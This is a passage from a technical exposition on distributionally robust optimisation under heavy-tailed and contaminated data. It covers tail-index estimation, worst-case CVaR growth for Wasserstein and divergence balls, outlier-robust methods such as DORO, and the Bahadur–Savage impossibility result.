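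A weaker moment assumption is easier to defend but gives a looser bound on the tail. Das and colleagues cite a study of Amazon book sales in which a tail index of about 1.2 fitted reasonably well. With that index the variance of demand is infinite, so Scarf's set excludes the true distribution whatever value of σ the bookseller enters. She could use a moment of order 1.1 instead. The exponent in Hölder's inequality is then only 0.09, so an event with probability 1% can still contribute 66% of the norm.

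Contamination makes a moment bound harder to justify, because the bound has to cover both the clean and contaminated shares of the data. Someone who believes that 1% of days could bring any outcome cannot also claim that the second moment is at most 4. That claim needs support from outside the data, just as an assumption of bounded outcomes does. Shape constraints suit contaminated data even less, because a faulty sensor or a second type of customer can produce a bump that a decreasing density rules out.

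The assumption is at least explicit, and the shopkeeper can vary it to see how much it matters. At the original costs, doubling the standard deviation of L in Scarf's model raises her order only from 1.94 to 2.38. If she accepts a shortage only once in 1,000 days, doubling it raises her order from 15 to 29.

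## How can the ambiguity set follow the tail of the data?

A worst-case risk can be finite but many times larger than the true risk. The gap often widens as losses become rarer, so a set that gives a reasonable worst-case risk for a one-in-a-hundred loss may give one that is far too large for a one-in-a-million loss. *Extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that extrapolates from the largest observations to still larger ones, helps measure how the gap grows and design sets that limit it.

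### Extrapolating from the largest losses

The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, the central result of extreme value theory, describes the largest of n independent observations. If this maximum, suitably shifted and rescaled, approaches a limiting distribution as n grows, the limit is a *generalised extreme value distribution*. Its shape parameter is 1/α for a power tail with tail index α and zero for tails like the normal or exponential. An analyst can split her data into blocks, fit this distribution to the blocks' largest values, and use the fit to estimate losses beyond any she has seen.

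Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis*, place a divergence ball around such a fit because the extrapolation rests on "unverifiable assumptions", a phrase they quote from Stuart Coles's 2001 textbook. One of their examples uses 100 draws from the distribution of L itself, whose true tail index is 3. The estimated index was 9.1 with blocks of five, 4.5 with blocks of ten and 1.4 with blocks of fifteen, and there is no natural way to choose the block size from the data.

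Their ball limits the Rényi divergence of order s. For s above 1, it is equivalent to a power-divergence ball with a different radius, so the largest probabilities it allows for losses above high thresholds have the same tail index as for power divergences, α(s − 1)/s, whatever the radius. If the reference has a normal or exponential tail, the worst-case tail remains light for every s above 1. But with Kullback–Leibler divergence around a standard light-tailed member of the family, the worst-case tail index drops to 1.

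The analyst can therefore choose s by taking the smallest tail index in her confidence interval and picking the s that makes the worst-case index equal to it. If the estimate is 3 and the interval extends down to 2, then s is 3. In the example with 100 draws, Blanchet and Murthy used s = 1.5 around the fit with index 9.1. This lowered the worst-case index to about 3, close to the true value, and the robust quantiles were above the true ones. With s = 2, the worst-case index would have been about 4.5, and the robust quantiles would have fallen below the true ones for sufficiently rare losses.

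By contrast, Birghila, Aigner and Engelke show in *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* that, over an order-1 Wasserstein ball of radius r, the largest probability of a loss above t is close to r/t for large t. This holds for any reference distribution with a tail index above 1, so a lighter reference tail does not make the worst-case tail lighter. With r = 0.1, a loss above 1,000 can have a probability of about one in 10,000, compared with one in a billion under L. For transport costs that grow like a higher power of the loss, which they also consider, the worst-case tail index equals that power, but, unlike the s of a divergence, the power cannot be chosen from the data.

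### How fast worst-case CVaR grows

These results concern probabilities and quantiles. Deo studies how quickly the worst case of CVaR and related risk measures grows as the share β of outcomes shrinks. For a power tail, CVaR itself grows roughly like β^(−1/α). For L, it is exactly 1.5β^(−1/3), so it rises tenfold whenever β falls by a factor of 1,000.

In a Wasserstein ball of order p, the worst distribution moves the entire worst share β upwards by the same distance, r/β^(1/p). The transport then uses the whole radius, and

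worst-case CVaR = CVaR_β(f) + r/β^(1/p).

For L at β = 0.001, an order-1 ball of radius 0.1 adds 0.1/0.001 = 100, which accounts for the rise from 15 to 115 in the earlier example. Moving the share upwards does not change its tail index, so each worst-case distribution still has index α. But the distance it moves grows as β shrinks and, for p below α, eventually exceeds the CVaR itself. The growth exponent then rises from 1/α to 1/p, which multiplies the growth rate on a log scale by α/p.

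A power divergence multiplies the exponent by s/(s − 1), provided that α > s/(s − 1), which is the condition for a finite worst case. For L and the chi-squared divergence, the exponent doubles from 1/3 to 2/3. The table compares the balls around L, with r = 0.1 for the Wasserstein balls and r = 0.01 for the chi-squared ball. The radii measure different things, so the columns are best compared by how they grow.

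| Share β | CVaR of L | Wasserstein, order 1 | Wasserstein, order 2 | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7.0 | 17 | 8.0 | 11 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 15 | 115 | 18 | 43 |
| 1 in a million | 150 | 100,150 | 250 | 4,070 |

For light tails the order changes, and the Wasserstein ball inflates CVaR more than a power divergence does. Suppose P(L > t) falls roughly like exp(−t^τ), with τ = 1 for an exponential distribution and τ = 2 for a normal one. CVaR grows only like a power of log(1/β), but the Wasserstein ball still adds r/β^(1/p), so on a log scale the ratio of worst-case to ordinary CVaR growth is infinite. An exponential loss with mean 1.5 has a CVaR of 22 at β = one in a million, and the order-1 ball raises it to about 100,000. A power divergence only multiplies CVaR by a factor that approaches (s/(s − 1))^(1/τ) as β shrinks. With chi-squared divergence, this limit is 2 for the exponential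 and 1.4 for the normal.

One remedy is to reduce the radius as β shrinks. To keep the order-1 worst case for L at 10% above the true CVaR, the radius would have to be 0.0015 at β = 0.001 and 0.000015 at β = 0.000001. Deo points out that this requires a different radius for each β, and that the right radius depends on the unknown tail.

A Wasserstein order above the tail index also prevents the inflation. With an order-4 ball around L, the added term grows like β^(−1/4), more slowly than the CVaR. But the ball excludes every distribution with a heavier power tail than L, so it offers no protection if the tail index is wrong.

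### A reference and a divergence that match the tail

Deo's own construction preserves the growth rate by combining a reference distribution that has the right tail with a divergence that excludes heavier ones.

The analyst first chooses an intermediate share β₀, much larger than β. It must be large enough that the losses above the corresponding quantile v₀ suffice to estimate the tail, but small enough that the power law holds beyond v₀. With 500 losses and β₀ = 0.1, 50 losses lie above v₀. She keeps the empirical distribution below v₀.

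She then estimates the tail index from the k losses above v₀. If the tail is an exact power law, the logarithm of L/v₀ for these losses is exponentially distributed with mean 1/α. The *Hill estimator* averages the logarithms:

1/α̂ = (1/k) Σ log( Z₍ᵢ₎ / Z₍ₖ₊₁₎ ), for i from 1 to k,

where Z₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th largest loss. Bhattacharya, Kallitsis and Stoev (2017), in *Trimming the Hill estimator*, give its standard error for an exact power law as (1/α)/√k. With 50 losses above v₀, this is 14% of the true value. A lower threshold reduces this error but may bring in losses that do not yet follow the power law.

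Next, she replaces the empirical tail beyond v₀ with the fitted one:

P(L > t) = β₀ (t/v₀)^(−α̂) for t > v₀.

For a light-tailed loss, Deo extrapolates −log P(L > t) as a power of t instead and estimates that power from two high quantiles.

Finally, she puts a divergence ball around this reference distribution, using

φ(u) = e^(u−1) − u.

This function grows exponentially, so making a rare loss much more likely quickly uses up the radius. If a loss has probability 10^(−9) and r = 0.01, a chi-squared ball allows it to become about 3,200 times more likely, but this ball allows a factor of at most 17. Any distribution with a smaller tail index than the reference has a likelihood ratio that grows like a power of the loss. The exponential of that ratio has an infinite mean under the reference, so the ball excludes the distribution at every radius.

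The convex conjugate of φ is (1 + y) log(1 + y) for the values of y that matter in the tail. This grows only slightly faster than y, so the worst-case CVaR is finite whenever α̂ is above 1. To compute this CVaR, the analyst draws losses from the fitted tail, combines them with the observed losses below v₀, and solves a convex problem in three variables.

If the outcome has several components, she can apply the method directly to the losses. Deo proves that a divergence ball around the distribution of outcomes gives the same worst-case CVaR as the corresponding ball around the distribution of losses. The loss distribution can change with the decision, so she may have to estimate the tail again for each decision she compares.

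### The theorem and its conditions

Deo proves that, for a power tail with α above 1, this construction gives

log(worst-case CVaR) / log(true CVaR) → 1 as β → 0.

The convergence is uniform over all radii in a bounded range and over all intermediate shares β₀ = β^θ, with θ kept away from 0 and 1. With estimated tails, the result holds almost surely as the sample grows if the estimator of the tail index converges for all these choices of β₀, as the Hill estimator does. The result covers levels such as β = 1/n and β = 1/n², where a sample of n contains about one relevant loss or none. A plain sample average would need many more than 1/β observations.

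For light tails the result is stronger, because the ratio of the two CVaRs converges to 1 without taking logarithms. For power tails, this ratio can grow. With the correct reference distribution for L and r = 0.01, the worst-case CVaR is about 27 at β = 0.001, or 1.8 times the true value, and about 357 at β = 10⁻⁶, or 2.4 times the true value. The ratio keeps growing as β falls, but only about as fast as the cube root of log(1/β). With a chi-squared ball of the same radius, the worst-case CVaR at β = 10⁻⁶ is 27 times the true value.

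The theorem does not cover lognormal losses, which is a serious gap for insurance. A lognormal distribution has no power tail, and Deo notes that it fails the light-tail condition because −log P(L > t) does not behave like a positive power of t. The analyst also has to decide whether the power-tail or light-tail version applies. As a rule of thumb, Deo suggests using the power-tail version if the Hill estimate α̂ is clearly below some cut-off. With 50 losses above v₀, a cut-off of 8 and a 5% error rate, α̂ would have to be below about 6.1.

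Deo illustrates the construction with a loss distributed like 3(L − 1), which also has tail index 3. At β = 0.01, with r = 0.1 and β₀ = 0.1, the results were:

| Reference distribution | Divergence | Worst-case CVaR relative to the true CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| extrapolated power tail | exponential | 1.1 |
| extrapolated power tail | chi-squared | 1.9 |
| Gaussian with the same mean and variance | chi-squared | 0.3 |

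The extrapolated reference used the true tail index and the true quantile v₀, so this example does not test for estimation error. Even with these true values, the reference alone gives only 0.63 times the true CVaR, because the loss does not yet follow an exact power law at v₀. The ball makes up the difference, and the result of 1.1 is partly due to a lucky choice of radius.

The Gaussian figure looks too low. With the stated parameters, a normal distribution with the same mean and variance already has a CVaR of 0.47 times the true value, and adding the ball can only increase it. Even so, the Gaussian reference understates the tail. In a light-tailed example, Deo reports ratios of 1.2 for the exponential divergence and 1.4 for chi-squared, so the choice of divergence matters less there.

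### If the tail index is wrong

The construction avoids inflating the risk by excluding heavier tails, so overestimating the tail index leaves the decision-maker exposed to tails that the set should have included. The next table shows an example in which the true losses follow L but the Hill estimate is 4 instead of 3. It uses β₀ = 0.1, the correct v₀ and an exponential-divergence ball with r = 0.01.

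| Share β | True CVaR | CVaR of the reference | Worst-case CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 15 | 9.1 | 14 |
| 1 in a million | 150 | 51 | 98 |
| 1 in a billion | 1,500 | 287 | 613 |

The ball nearly compensates for the error at one in 1,000, but the shortfall grows as losses become rarer. Raising the radius tenfold, to 0.1, increases the worst case at one in a million only from 98 to 102. Deo presents insensitivity to the radius as an advantage, since the user does not have to tune it carefully, but it also means that a larger radius adds little protection against a wrong tail index.

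An error of this size is not unusual. With 200 draws from L and β₀ = 0.1, the Hill estimator uses 20 losses and gives an index above 4 in about one in eight samples. With 500 draws and 50 losses, this happens in about 3% of samples. The theorem guarantees that the error disappears as the sample grows, but it doesn't guarantee a small error in any particular sample.

An analyst with an estimate of 4 from 20 losses could instead follow Blanchet and Murthy. An approximate 95% confidence interval for 1/α includes an index as low as 2.8, so the analyst would use a power divergence with s = 3.3. The resulting worst-case CVaR grows like β^(−1/2.8), slightly faster than the true CVaR, so it provides protection at very small β if the radius is not too small. But it is too cautious if the index really is 4. No ambiguity set can avoid this caution and still protect against an index of 2.8, because its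 worst-case CVaR must grow at least as fast as the CVaR of any distribution it contains.

Outliers create a further problem because the Hill estimator relies on the observations that errors are most likely to distort. Suppose 20 losses above v₀ would give an estimated index α of 3, but a clerk adds a zero to one of them. The estimate of 1/α rises by log(10)/20, or 0.115, and the estimated index falls to 2.2. The reference CVaR doubles from 15 to 31 at one in 1,000, and rises from 150 to about 680 at one in a million. If the clerk instead multiplies the loss by a million, the estimated index falls below 1 and the CVaR becomes infinite.

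Errors can also make the tail look too light. If half the observations above v₀ are errors just above it, the estimated tail index roughly doubles. Deo tests the method on power-tailed and light-tailed losses mixed with a 10% share of lognormal outcomes, but treats the lognormal outcomes as part of the true distribution. The tests therefore do not show what happens when the largest observations are errors.

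Bhattacharya and colleagues' *Data-adaptive trimming of the Hill estimator and detection of outliers* (2018) proposes a *trimmed Hill estimator* for data whose largest k₀ observations may be corrupt. The estimator replaces each of them with the largest remaining loss and divides the sum of logarithms by k − k₀ instead of k. For an exact power law, this corrects the bias from trimming, and the standard error rises only to (1/α)/√(k − k₀). They choose k₀ by comparing estimates with successive amounts of trimming and looking for a change too abrupt for a power law. In one of their examples, accounting for six outliers substantially changes the estimated tail.

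The method treats a break in the power law as a sign of corruption, so it can mistake a real break for corruption. Blanchet and Murthy consider a loss that jumps by 50 whenever an underlying power-law variable exceeds 5, as might happen when a flood overtops a barrier. From 2,000 observations, standard extreme-value fits mostly gave confidence intervals far below the true one-in-1,000 loss. Their robust bound covered it but was conservative, and they chose the divergence using outside knowledge that the loss had a finite mean.

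## What changes when the training data are contaminated?

Robust objectives give the most weight to the largest losses, and recording errors often look like large losses. Suppose a sample has 99 losses of 1 and one of 1,000. Its average is 10.99, and its CVaR over the worst 5% is (1,000 + 4)/5, or 200.8. A chi-squared ball of radius 0.01 around the sample gives a worst-case mean of 20.9, because the worst distribution nearly doubles the weight on the loss of 1,000. If the analyst drops that loss, all three figures fall to 1.

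The same errors can affect a robust decision far more than an ordinary one. Suppose demand follows L, but a clerk records 1% of demands as 1,000. A shopkeeper who minimises her average cost over a large set of these records orders 1.56 instead of 1.54. Her best order is a quantile of demand, which a few very large values hardly change. If she instead minimises CVaR over the worst 2% of costs, the errors raise her order from 4.4 to 728, because the erroneous records make up half of that 2% and she can reduce their cost only by ordering more.

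Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, found this sensitivity when they trained models on 5,049 records to predict whether offenders would reoffend. Neural networks trained with CVaR or a chi-squared ball were less accurate than one trained on the average loss, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. The researchers then deleted the 200 records with the highest loss, retrained the ordinary model, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 records. The robust methods became stable on the remaining data. Flipping 20% of the labels made them unstable again but had little effect on ordinary training.

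The label test is better evidence because those labels were certainly wrong, whereas the 1,000 deleted records may have included correct ones that the model predicted badly. Some of these could belong to the minority groups that robust training is supposed to protect.

### If the outlier is genuine

Suppose an insurer offers to cover every loss for 5 per period. If the loss of 1,000 is an error, going without cover costs 1 per period, so buying the policy wastes 4. If the loss is genuine and recurs once in 100 periods, going without cover costs 10.99 on average, so buying the policy saves about 6. Buying lowers the average cost if the probability that the record is genuine is above 40%. Someone who minimises CVaR over the full sample buys the policy whatever that probability is, and someone who trims the loss first never buys it.

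A larger sample may not show whether extreme losses are real or the result of contamination. For example, each recorded loss might have a 99% chance of being 1 and a 1% chance of being 1,000. The records could be accurate, or every true loss could be 1 and the records of 1,000 could be contamination. Samples of any size have the same distribution in both cases, but the true CVaR at 5% is 200.8 in the first and 1 in the second. Any estimate must therefore be wrong by at least 99.9 in one of them. To choose between them, the analyst needs outside evidence, such as the original invoice or a second sensor, or an assumption about the clean distribution.

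A moment bound is one such assumption. If the second moment of clean losses is at most σ², then by Hölder's inequality a genuine share ε of the losses can contribute at most σ√ε to the mean. With σ = 2 and ε = 1%, that limit is 0.2. If 1% of the losses are at 1,000, they contribute 10 to the mean, so the analyst can dismiss them as contamination. If they are at 20, they contribute only 0.2 and could be either genuine or contamination. The mean can differ by about 0.2 between these two explanations, however large the sample is.

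Blanchet and colleagues describe a general form of this limit. Up to constants, the best achievable error is the larger of the ordinary sampling error and the greatest difference between clean distributions that could have produced the same data after contamination.

### Optimism about the past, pessimism about the future

The pessimistic approach to deployment contamination and the optimistic approach to training contamination correspond to two games against nature that differ in who moves first. Blanchet and colleagues point out that with training contamination, nature must move before seeing the decision, and the data still contain information about the clean distribution.

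Applying the worst case to past data can remove clean points and keep contaminated ones. The reverse contamination set around the sample of 100 contains every distribution obtained by deleting 1% of its probability. The worst case comes from deleting a loss of 1 and keeping the loss of 1,000, which gives a mean of 11.09. Deleting the loss of 1,000 instead gives the best case, a mean of 1.

Minimising over both the decision and the possible clean distributions therefore discounts outliers. Blanchet and colleagues cite a result by Jiang and Xie, who estimate a centre by minimising a weighted sum of squared errors over both the centre and the weights. Under one constraint on the weights, the solution is the sample median. However, such joint problems are typically non-convex, so an algorithm may stop at a poor solution.

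Chan and colleagues object that this optimistic problem is the antithesis of a robust one, and that its advocates justify it only by comparison with established robust estimators. They start instead from a confidence set. It contains a distribution P if there is some Q such that

KL(Pₙ, Q) ≤ r and TV(Q, P) ≤ ε,

where Pₙ is the contaminated sample. The Kullback–Leibler part allows for sampling error and the total variation part for contamination. They prove that this is the smallest set for which the probability of missing the clean distribution falls faster than e^(−rn).

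Without further assumptions, the worst-case risk over this smallest set is still infinite for an unbounded loss, even at ε = 0. The divergence is measured from the sample to Q, so Q can place a share 1 − e^(−r) of its probability anywhere, which is about 1% at r = 0.01.

The result changes if the clean distribution belongs to a known parametric family. Suppose clean outcomes are normal with variance 1, the true mean is zero, and 1% of the data are errors at 1,000. In a very large sample, zero is the only mean consistent with 1% contamination, so the errors do no harm. Errors that resemble clean data are more damaging, because two normal distributions with means up to 0.05 apart can be consistent with the same data.

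Chan and colleagues conclude that the usual conservatism comes from leaving the clean distribution unrestricted rather than from taking the worst case. For log-concave location families, they prove that their set is never wider than a confidence interval based on Huber's 1964 estimator. This result does not cover power tails, because log-concave densities have tails no heavier than exponential.

### Trimming before taking the worst case

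Many applications have both kinds of contamination, so the decision-maker has to clean the data and then guard against a later shift. DORO, the method of Zhai and colleagues, does this by minimising

inf over P′ of sup over Q with D_φ(Q, P′) ≤ r of E_Q[f_x],

where P′ ranges over the reverse contamination set of the training distribution. For a given decision, the best P′ leaves out the share ε with the largest losses. The supremum then protects against a reweighting of what remains.

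In each training step, the algorithm sorts the losses in a batch, ignores the largest fraction ε of them, and updates the model using the CVaR or chi-squared objective on the rest. A record ignored in one step can count again in a later step once the model fits it better.

If clean losses have a bounded kth moment, the CVaR of DORO's minimiser exceeds the best achievable value by at most a constant times ε^(1−1/k). For chi-squared balls, the rate is ε^(1/2−1/k), with k above 2. Zhai and colleagues prove both rates and show that no method can improve on them in general. For a loss with the tail of L, k must be below 3, so the exponents are just under 2/3 and 1/6. Cutting the contamination share by a factor of 100 therefore reduces the CVaR bound by a factor of about 20, but the chi-squared bound by a factor of only about 2.

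If the data were clean, trimming makes the estimate of CVaR too low. When DORO trims 1% of a very large sample from L, no loss above 4.64 remains. CVaR at 5% then falls from 4.1 to 3.2, and CVaR at 0.1% from 15 to 4.6. A trimming share larger than β therefore removes all the losses that CVaR is meant to measure.

The user must choose ε, and the guarantee holds only if ε is at least the true share of contaminated data. In one experiment with face images, accuracy for the worst-off group peaked at ε = 0.5%, and Zhai and colleagues conjecture that this is close to the true error rate. But they selected their models using validation data with group labels, which a user may not have.

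Li and colleagues point out that the guarantee applies to the exact minimiser, and that the practical algorithm has no proof that it gets close to that minimiser. *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* notes that DORO does not protect against small movements of the data points. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adds the same kind of optimistic trimming to a Bayesian nonparametric method, which otherwise also tends to overemphasise outliers.

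### Transport, trimming and a moment constraint

*Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* assumes that the clean points first move within a limited Wasserstein distance and that an adversary then corrupts a share ε of the data. The ambiguity set's transport radius r covers both this movement and sampling error. The set's distance ignores the share ε of mass that contributes most to it, which allows for the outliers. A moment constraint excludes distributions too spread out to be clean.

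The example with 99 losses of 1 and one of 1,000 shows why the moment constraint is necessary. The next table uses an order-1 set with r = 0.1 and ε = 1%, and only the data are trimmed. The moment constraint requires the mean squared distance from 1 to be at most 4.

| Conditions on the set | Worst-case mean |
|---|---|
| transport only | 11.09 |
| transport and trimming | 11.19 |
| transport, trimming and moment constraint | 1.10 |

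Trimming alone makes the ambiguity set larger, so the worst case rises. The set now includes the clean distribution, but it also still includes the contaminated one until the moment constraint removes it. In the paper's basic definition of the set, the trimmed probability mass can also be placed anywhere, so the worst case would be infinite without the constraint. With the constraint and r = 0, the worst case is 1.20, which is the clean mean of 1 plus σ√ε.

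The paper measures success by *excess risk*, the amount by which the chosen decision's expected loss under the clean distribution exceeds that of the best decision. At order 1 the bound is

excess risk ≤ K ( 2r/(1 − ε) + 2τ ).

K is the Lipschitz constant of the best decision's loss, so the losses of other decisions may be much steeper. τ is the furthest, in Wasserstein distance, that any distribution in the assumed clean class can move after deleting a share 2ε of its mass and rescaling the rest. For L with ε = 1%, deleting the largest 2% of losses moves the distribution by 0.08.

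If the outcome has d dimensions and its variance is at most 1 in every direction, the bound is of order K(r + √(dε)). No method can improve on this order for every class of losses with slope at most K. With ε = 1%, the contamination term √(dε) is 0.1 in one dimension and 1 in 100 dimensions. If the best decision's loss depends on only a few linear combinations of the coordinates, the number of those combinations replaces d.

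For order 2, a variance bound alone gives an error that does not shrink as ε falls, because a rare event can account for a fixed share of the second moment. Squared losses under a second-moment bound have the same problem. The error does shrink with ε if the clean data have lighter tails.

To compute the decision, the analyst first estimates the centre with a trimmed mean. The worst-case risk then has a finite convex reformulation if the loss is the maximum of finitely many concave functions. To match the error bound, she needs to know the size of the initial movement and either ε or σ, each to within a constant factor. Upper bounds on all three give a looser guarantee.

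Li and colleagues argue that this approach is better suited to outliers at deployment. They show that, as the radius shrinks to zero, its objective becomes a form of CVaR, which discards the smallest losses and keeps the outliers. But they leave out the moment constraint, so their criticism applies mainly when that constraint is loose. In the example, raising the constraint's limit from 4 to 10,100 brings the worst-case mean back to 11.19. The protection therefore depends on a value of σ that cannot be determined from the contaminated data alone.

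### Robust estimation inside the algorithm

Li and colleagues keep cleaning and hedging separate. Their aim is to minimise the worst-case risk over an order-1 Wasserstein ball around the clean distribution P₀, using a sample in which an adversary has replaced a share ε of the points after inspecting them all. They consider linear prediction rules with coefficients w and convex losses with slope at most K. If only the input variables can shift, the worst-case risk is

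E_P₀[loss] + rK‖w‖.

The second term accounts for the later shift and does not depend on the data, so contamination affects only the estimate of the first term.

To reduce that term, an ordinary algorithm would average βᵢξᵢ over the data, where ξᵢ is the vector of inputs for observation i and βᵢ is the slope of the loss at that observation. A single corrupt ξᵢ could shift this average by any amount. Li and colleagues replace the average with a robust mean, an estimate that can tolerate a share of arbitrary vectors. The slopes are bounded, so multiplying the clean inputs by them cannot greatly increase the variance of those inputs. The robust mean therefore remains accurate even though the βᵢ change at every step.

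The algorithm still updates each βᵢ from the raw data. A corrupt observation may therefore have the wrong slope, but the robust mean already allows that observation to be arbitrary.

With inputs whose variance is at most σ² in every direction, the resulting decision comes within a constant times

σK‖w*‖√ε

of the best robust objective, where w* holds the best coefficients and the algorithm starts from zero. This holds with high probability once the sample size is of order (d log d)/ε. Reducing the contamination share by a factor of four halves the bound. Unlike the general bound for outlier-robust Wasserstein sets, it has no separate factor of √d, though it covers a narrower class of problems. At r = 0, the problem becomes ordinary outlier-robust learning, and at ε = 0 it becomes ordinary Wasserstein optimisation.

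The restriction to losses of limited slope is less severe than it seems, because losses that grow faster than linearly have infinite worst-case risk over an order-1 ball. The variance condition matters more for heavy tails, because it rules out inputs with a tail index below 2. It does not restrict the labels (the values that the rule predicts).

### A robust model at the centre

Another option is to make the reference distribution robust before building a set around it. *Decision Making under Model Misspecification* (2025) does this with Bayesian ambiguity sets. It averages the model over a posterior designed to tolerate a wrong model, then puts a maximum mean discrepancy ball around the resulting predictive distribution.

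A kernel can provide this tolerance. With a Gaussian kernel, an observation at 1,000 has almost no similarity to a model concentrated near 1, and small changes in the model's parameters do not alter that. The observation therefore has little effect on a fit that minimises kernel distance. If a normal distribution were fitted to the same 100 losses by maximum likelihood, the observation would raise its mean from 1 to 10.99.

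When losses are unbounded, the worst-case risk over a ball built with a bounded kernel is infinite, even if the ball is centred on a robust estimate. The robust fit also discounts genuine extremes as much as errors, so the tail of the reference distribution comes mostly from the chosen model.

### What each method assumes about clean data

The methods also differ in what they allow to happen after the decision.

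| Method | Assumption about clean data | Conditions at deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence set restricted to a family | the family contains the clean distribution | clean distribution |
| DORO | losses have a bounded moment of sufficient order | reweighting of the clean distribution |
| Outlier-robust Wasserstein set | bounded variance, or a lighter tail | clean distribution, in the excess-risk bound |
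| Algorithm of Li and colleagues | inputs have bounded variance | order-1 Wasserstein shift |
| Robust Bayesian set | a parametric model is a useful approximation | distributions close to the fitted model in kernel distance |
| Bulk set | the sample itself is clean | a share ε from another distribution |

Chen and colleagues designed bulk sets for contamination at deployment. A bulk set is guaranteed to leave out at most γ of the probability under the distribution that produced the calibration sample. If that sample is contaminated, this distribution is the mixture (1 − ε)P₀ + εH. The clean distribution P₀ has weight 1 − ε in the mixture, so its probability outside the set is at most γ/(1 − ε), which is 5.05% when γ = 5% and ε = 1%. If an adversary can also remove clean data, as in the total variation model, the limit is γ + ε, or 6%.

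The coverage guarantee is therefore almost unchanged, but the region may become far too large. If γ is 0.5% and 1% of the records are errors at 1,000, the region must include at least half of those errors, so it must extend to 1,000. Allowing for 1% contamination at deployment then adds about 10 to the worst-case mean, even if all clean losses are far below 1,000. The errors also raise the average loss within the region and can distort any moment bound estimated from the data to cover losses outside the region.

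## What can a finite heavy-tailed sample guarantee?

A finite sample cannot give a useful upper limit on an expected loss unless the analyst restricts the tail in advance. Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved this for a broad class of distributions in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*.

### The loss that the sample misses

Suppose a procedure turns n observed losses into a number U that is at least the true mean with probability 1 − δ, for every distribution of non-negative losses with a finite mean. Let P be one of these distributions. Mix into it a tiny probability η of a huge loss M:

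Q = (1 − η) P + η (a loss of M).

However small η is, a large enough M lifts the mean of Q above any chosen number B. The guarantee then requires U ≥ B with probability at least 1 − δ under Q. But a sample from Q misses the added loss with probability (1 − η)^n, which is at least 1 − nη, and then looks exactly like a sample from P. So under P as well,

Pr(U ≥ B) ≥ 1 − δ − nη.

Since we can make η as small and B as large as we like, U is infinite with probability at least 1 − δ. A valid 95% upper limit is therefore infinite in at least 95% of samples, even if every loss is 1.

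For the running example L, adding a one-in-a-million chance of a loss of one billion raises the mean from 1.5 to about 1,001.5, but a sample of 100 will almost certainly contain no such loss.

Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, lists three conditions on the class of distributions: every member has a finite mean, every real number is the mean of some member, and any mixture of two members is also a member. The result does not apply to the class of normal distributions because a mixture of two of them is generally not normal.

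Knowing only that the variance is finite doesn't limit the mean, because adding a single loss M leaves the variance finite however large M is. Knowing the tail index isn't enough either. If a share η of losses follows the distribution of M × L and the rest follow L, the tail index is still 3, but the mean is 1.5(1 − η + ηM), which grows without limit as M grows. The analyst needs a numerical bound, such as a largest possible loss or a limit σ² on the second moment. As before, the second-moment limit caps the added loss's contribution to the mean at σ√η, which goes to zero as η does.

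Probabilities are easier to bound than means, because missing an event of probability η changes any probability by at most η. Calibrating a bulk set on held-out data therefore needs no moment assumption.

### The tail assumption in each design

Every finite-sample guarantee for the expected value of an unbounded loss relies on a restriction of this kind, but the designs differ in where they impose it.

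| Design | What the analyst assumes about the tail |
|---|---|
| Bounded outcomes | a largest possible loss |
| Moment set | a numerical moment limit that the true distribution satisfies |
| Convex tail density | a moment limit as well, if the loss is unbounded |
| Divergence ball around a fitted model | the ball contains the true distribution, and the model's loss has the moments that the divergence requires |
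| Wasserstein ball around a sample | a tail condition strong enough to fix the radius |
| Extrapolated tail | the fitted form holds beyond the threshold, with an error that vanishes only as the sample grows |
| Bulk set | nothing for its coverage, but a moment limit for losses outside it |

### Why Wasserstein radii assume light tails

Researchers often choose the radius r of a Wasserstein ball around a sample so that the ball contains the true distribution with probability 1 − δ. At order 1, the means of two distributions cannot differ by more than the distance between them, so the sample mean plus r is an upper limit on the true mean with at least that probability. No finite upper limit computed from the data can have this guarantee for every distribution with a finite mean, so no finite radius can either.

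*Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization* (Van Parys and Zwart, 2026) traces how the literature dealt with this. Early guarantees used Dudley's 1969 result that, for bounded outcomes, the expected distance between the sample and the true distribution shrinks like n^(−1/d) in d dimensions. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn extended the guarantees to light tails by assuming that exp(‖ξ‖^a) has a finite mean for some a > 1. This assumption excludes the exponential distribution and every power tail.

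Under light tails, the chance of a large error in the sample mean falls exponentially with n. With a power tail, one very large observation can cause such an error, and the chance that the sample mean exceeds the true mean by more than r is about n P(L > nr) for large n. For L, this chance is about one in 1,000 when n = 1,000 and r = 0.1. When δ is small, cutting δ by a factor of 1,000 multiplies the necessary radius by about ten.

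The radius can also shrink very slowly as the sample grows. In one dimension, the order-1 distance is the area between the true and empirical curves of tail probabilities. The sample puts no probability beyond its largest observation, so the distance is at least the area under the true curve beyond that point. For a tail index α between 1 and 2, the largest observation is typically of order n^(1/α), and this area shrinks like n^(−(1−1/α)). At α = 1.1, halving the area requires about 2,000 times as much data. If P(L > t) falls like 1/(t (log t)²), the mean is still finite, but the area shrinks only like 1/log n, so halving it requires squaring the sample size.

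Heavier tails with a finite mean give even slower rates. Van Parys and Zwart report that Pflug and Wozabal, citing a 1978 result by Kersting, pointed out in 2007 that the radius may shrink arbitrarily slowly if the tails are heavy enough.

### Controlling only the losses that matter

A ball that contains the whole distribution gives the decision-maker more than she needs, since she cares only about the expected losses of the decisions open to her. Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes*, define the ambiguity set through those losses. It contains every Q that satisfies

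E_Q[f_z(ξ)] ≤ (1/n) Σ f_z(ξᵢ) + r for every feasible decision z,

together with a limit on the second moment, E_Q[‖ξ‖²] ≤ Ω.

An *integral probability metric* measures the distance between two distributions by the largest difference in their expectations over a family of functions. The order-1 Wasserstein distance uses all functions with slope at most 1. The *targeted* version uses only the loss functions of feasible decisions, and it limits only increases in expected loss. If a shop's cost is the sum of separate costs for each product, dependence between the products' demands does not affect the expected cost of any order or, therefore, the targeted constraint. A Wasserstein ball that contains the true distribution must be large enough to cover errors in that dependence too.

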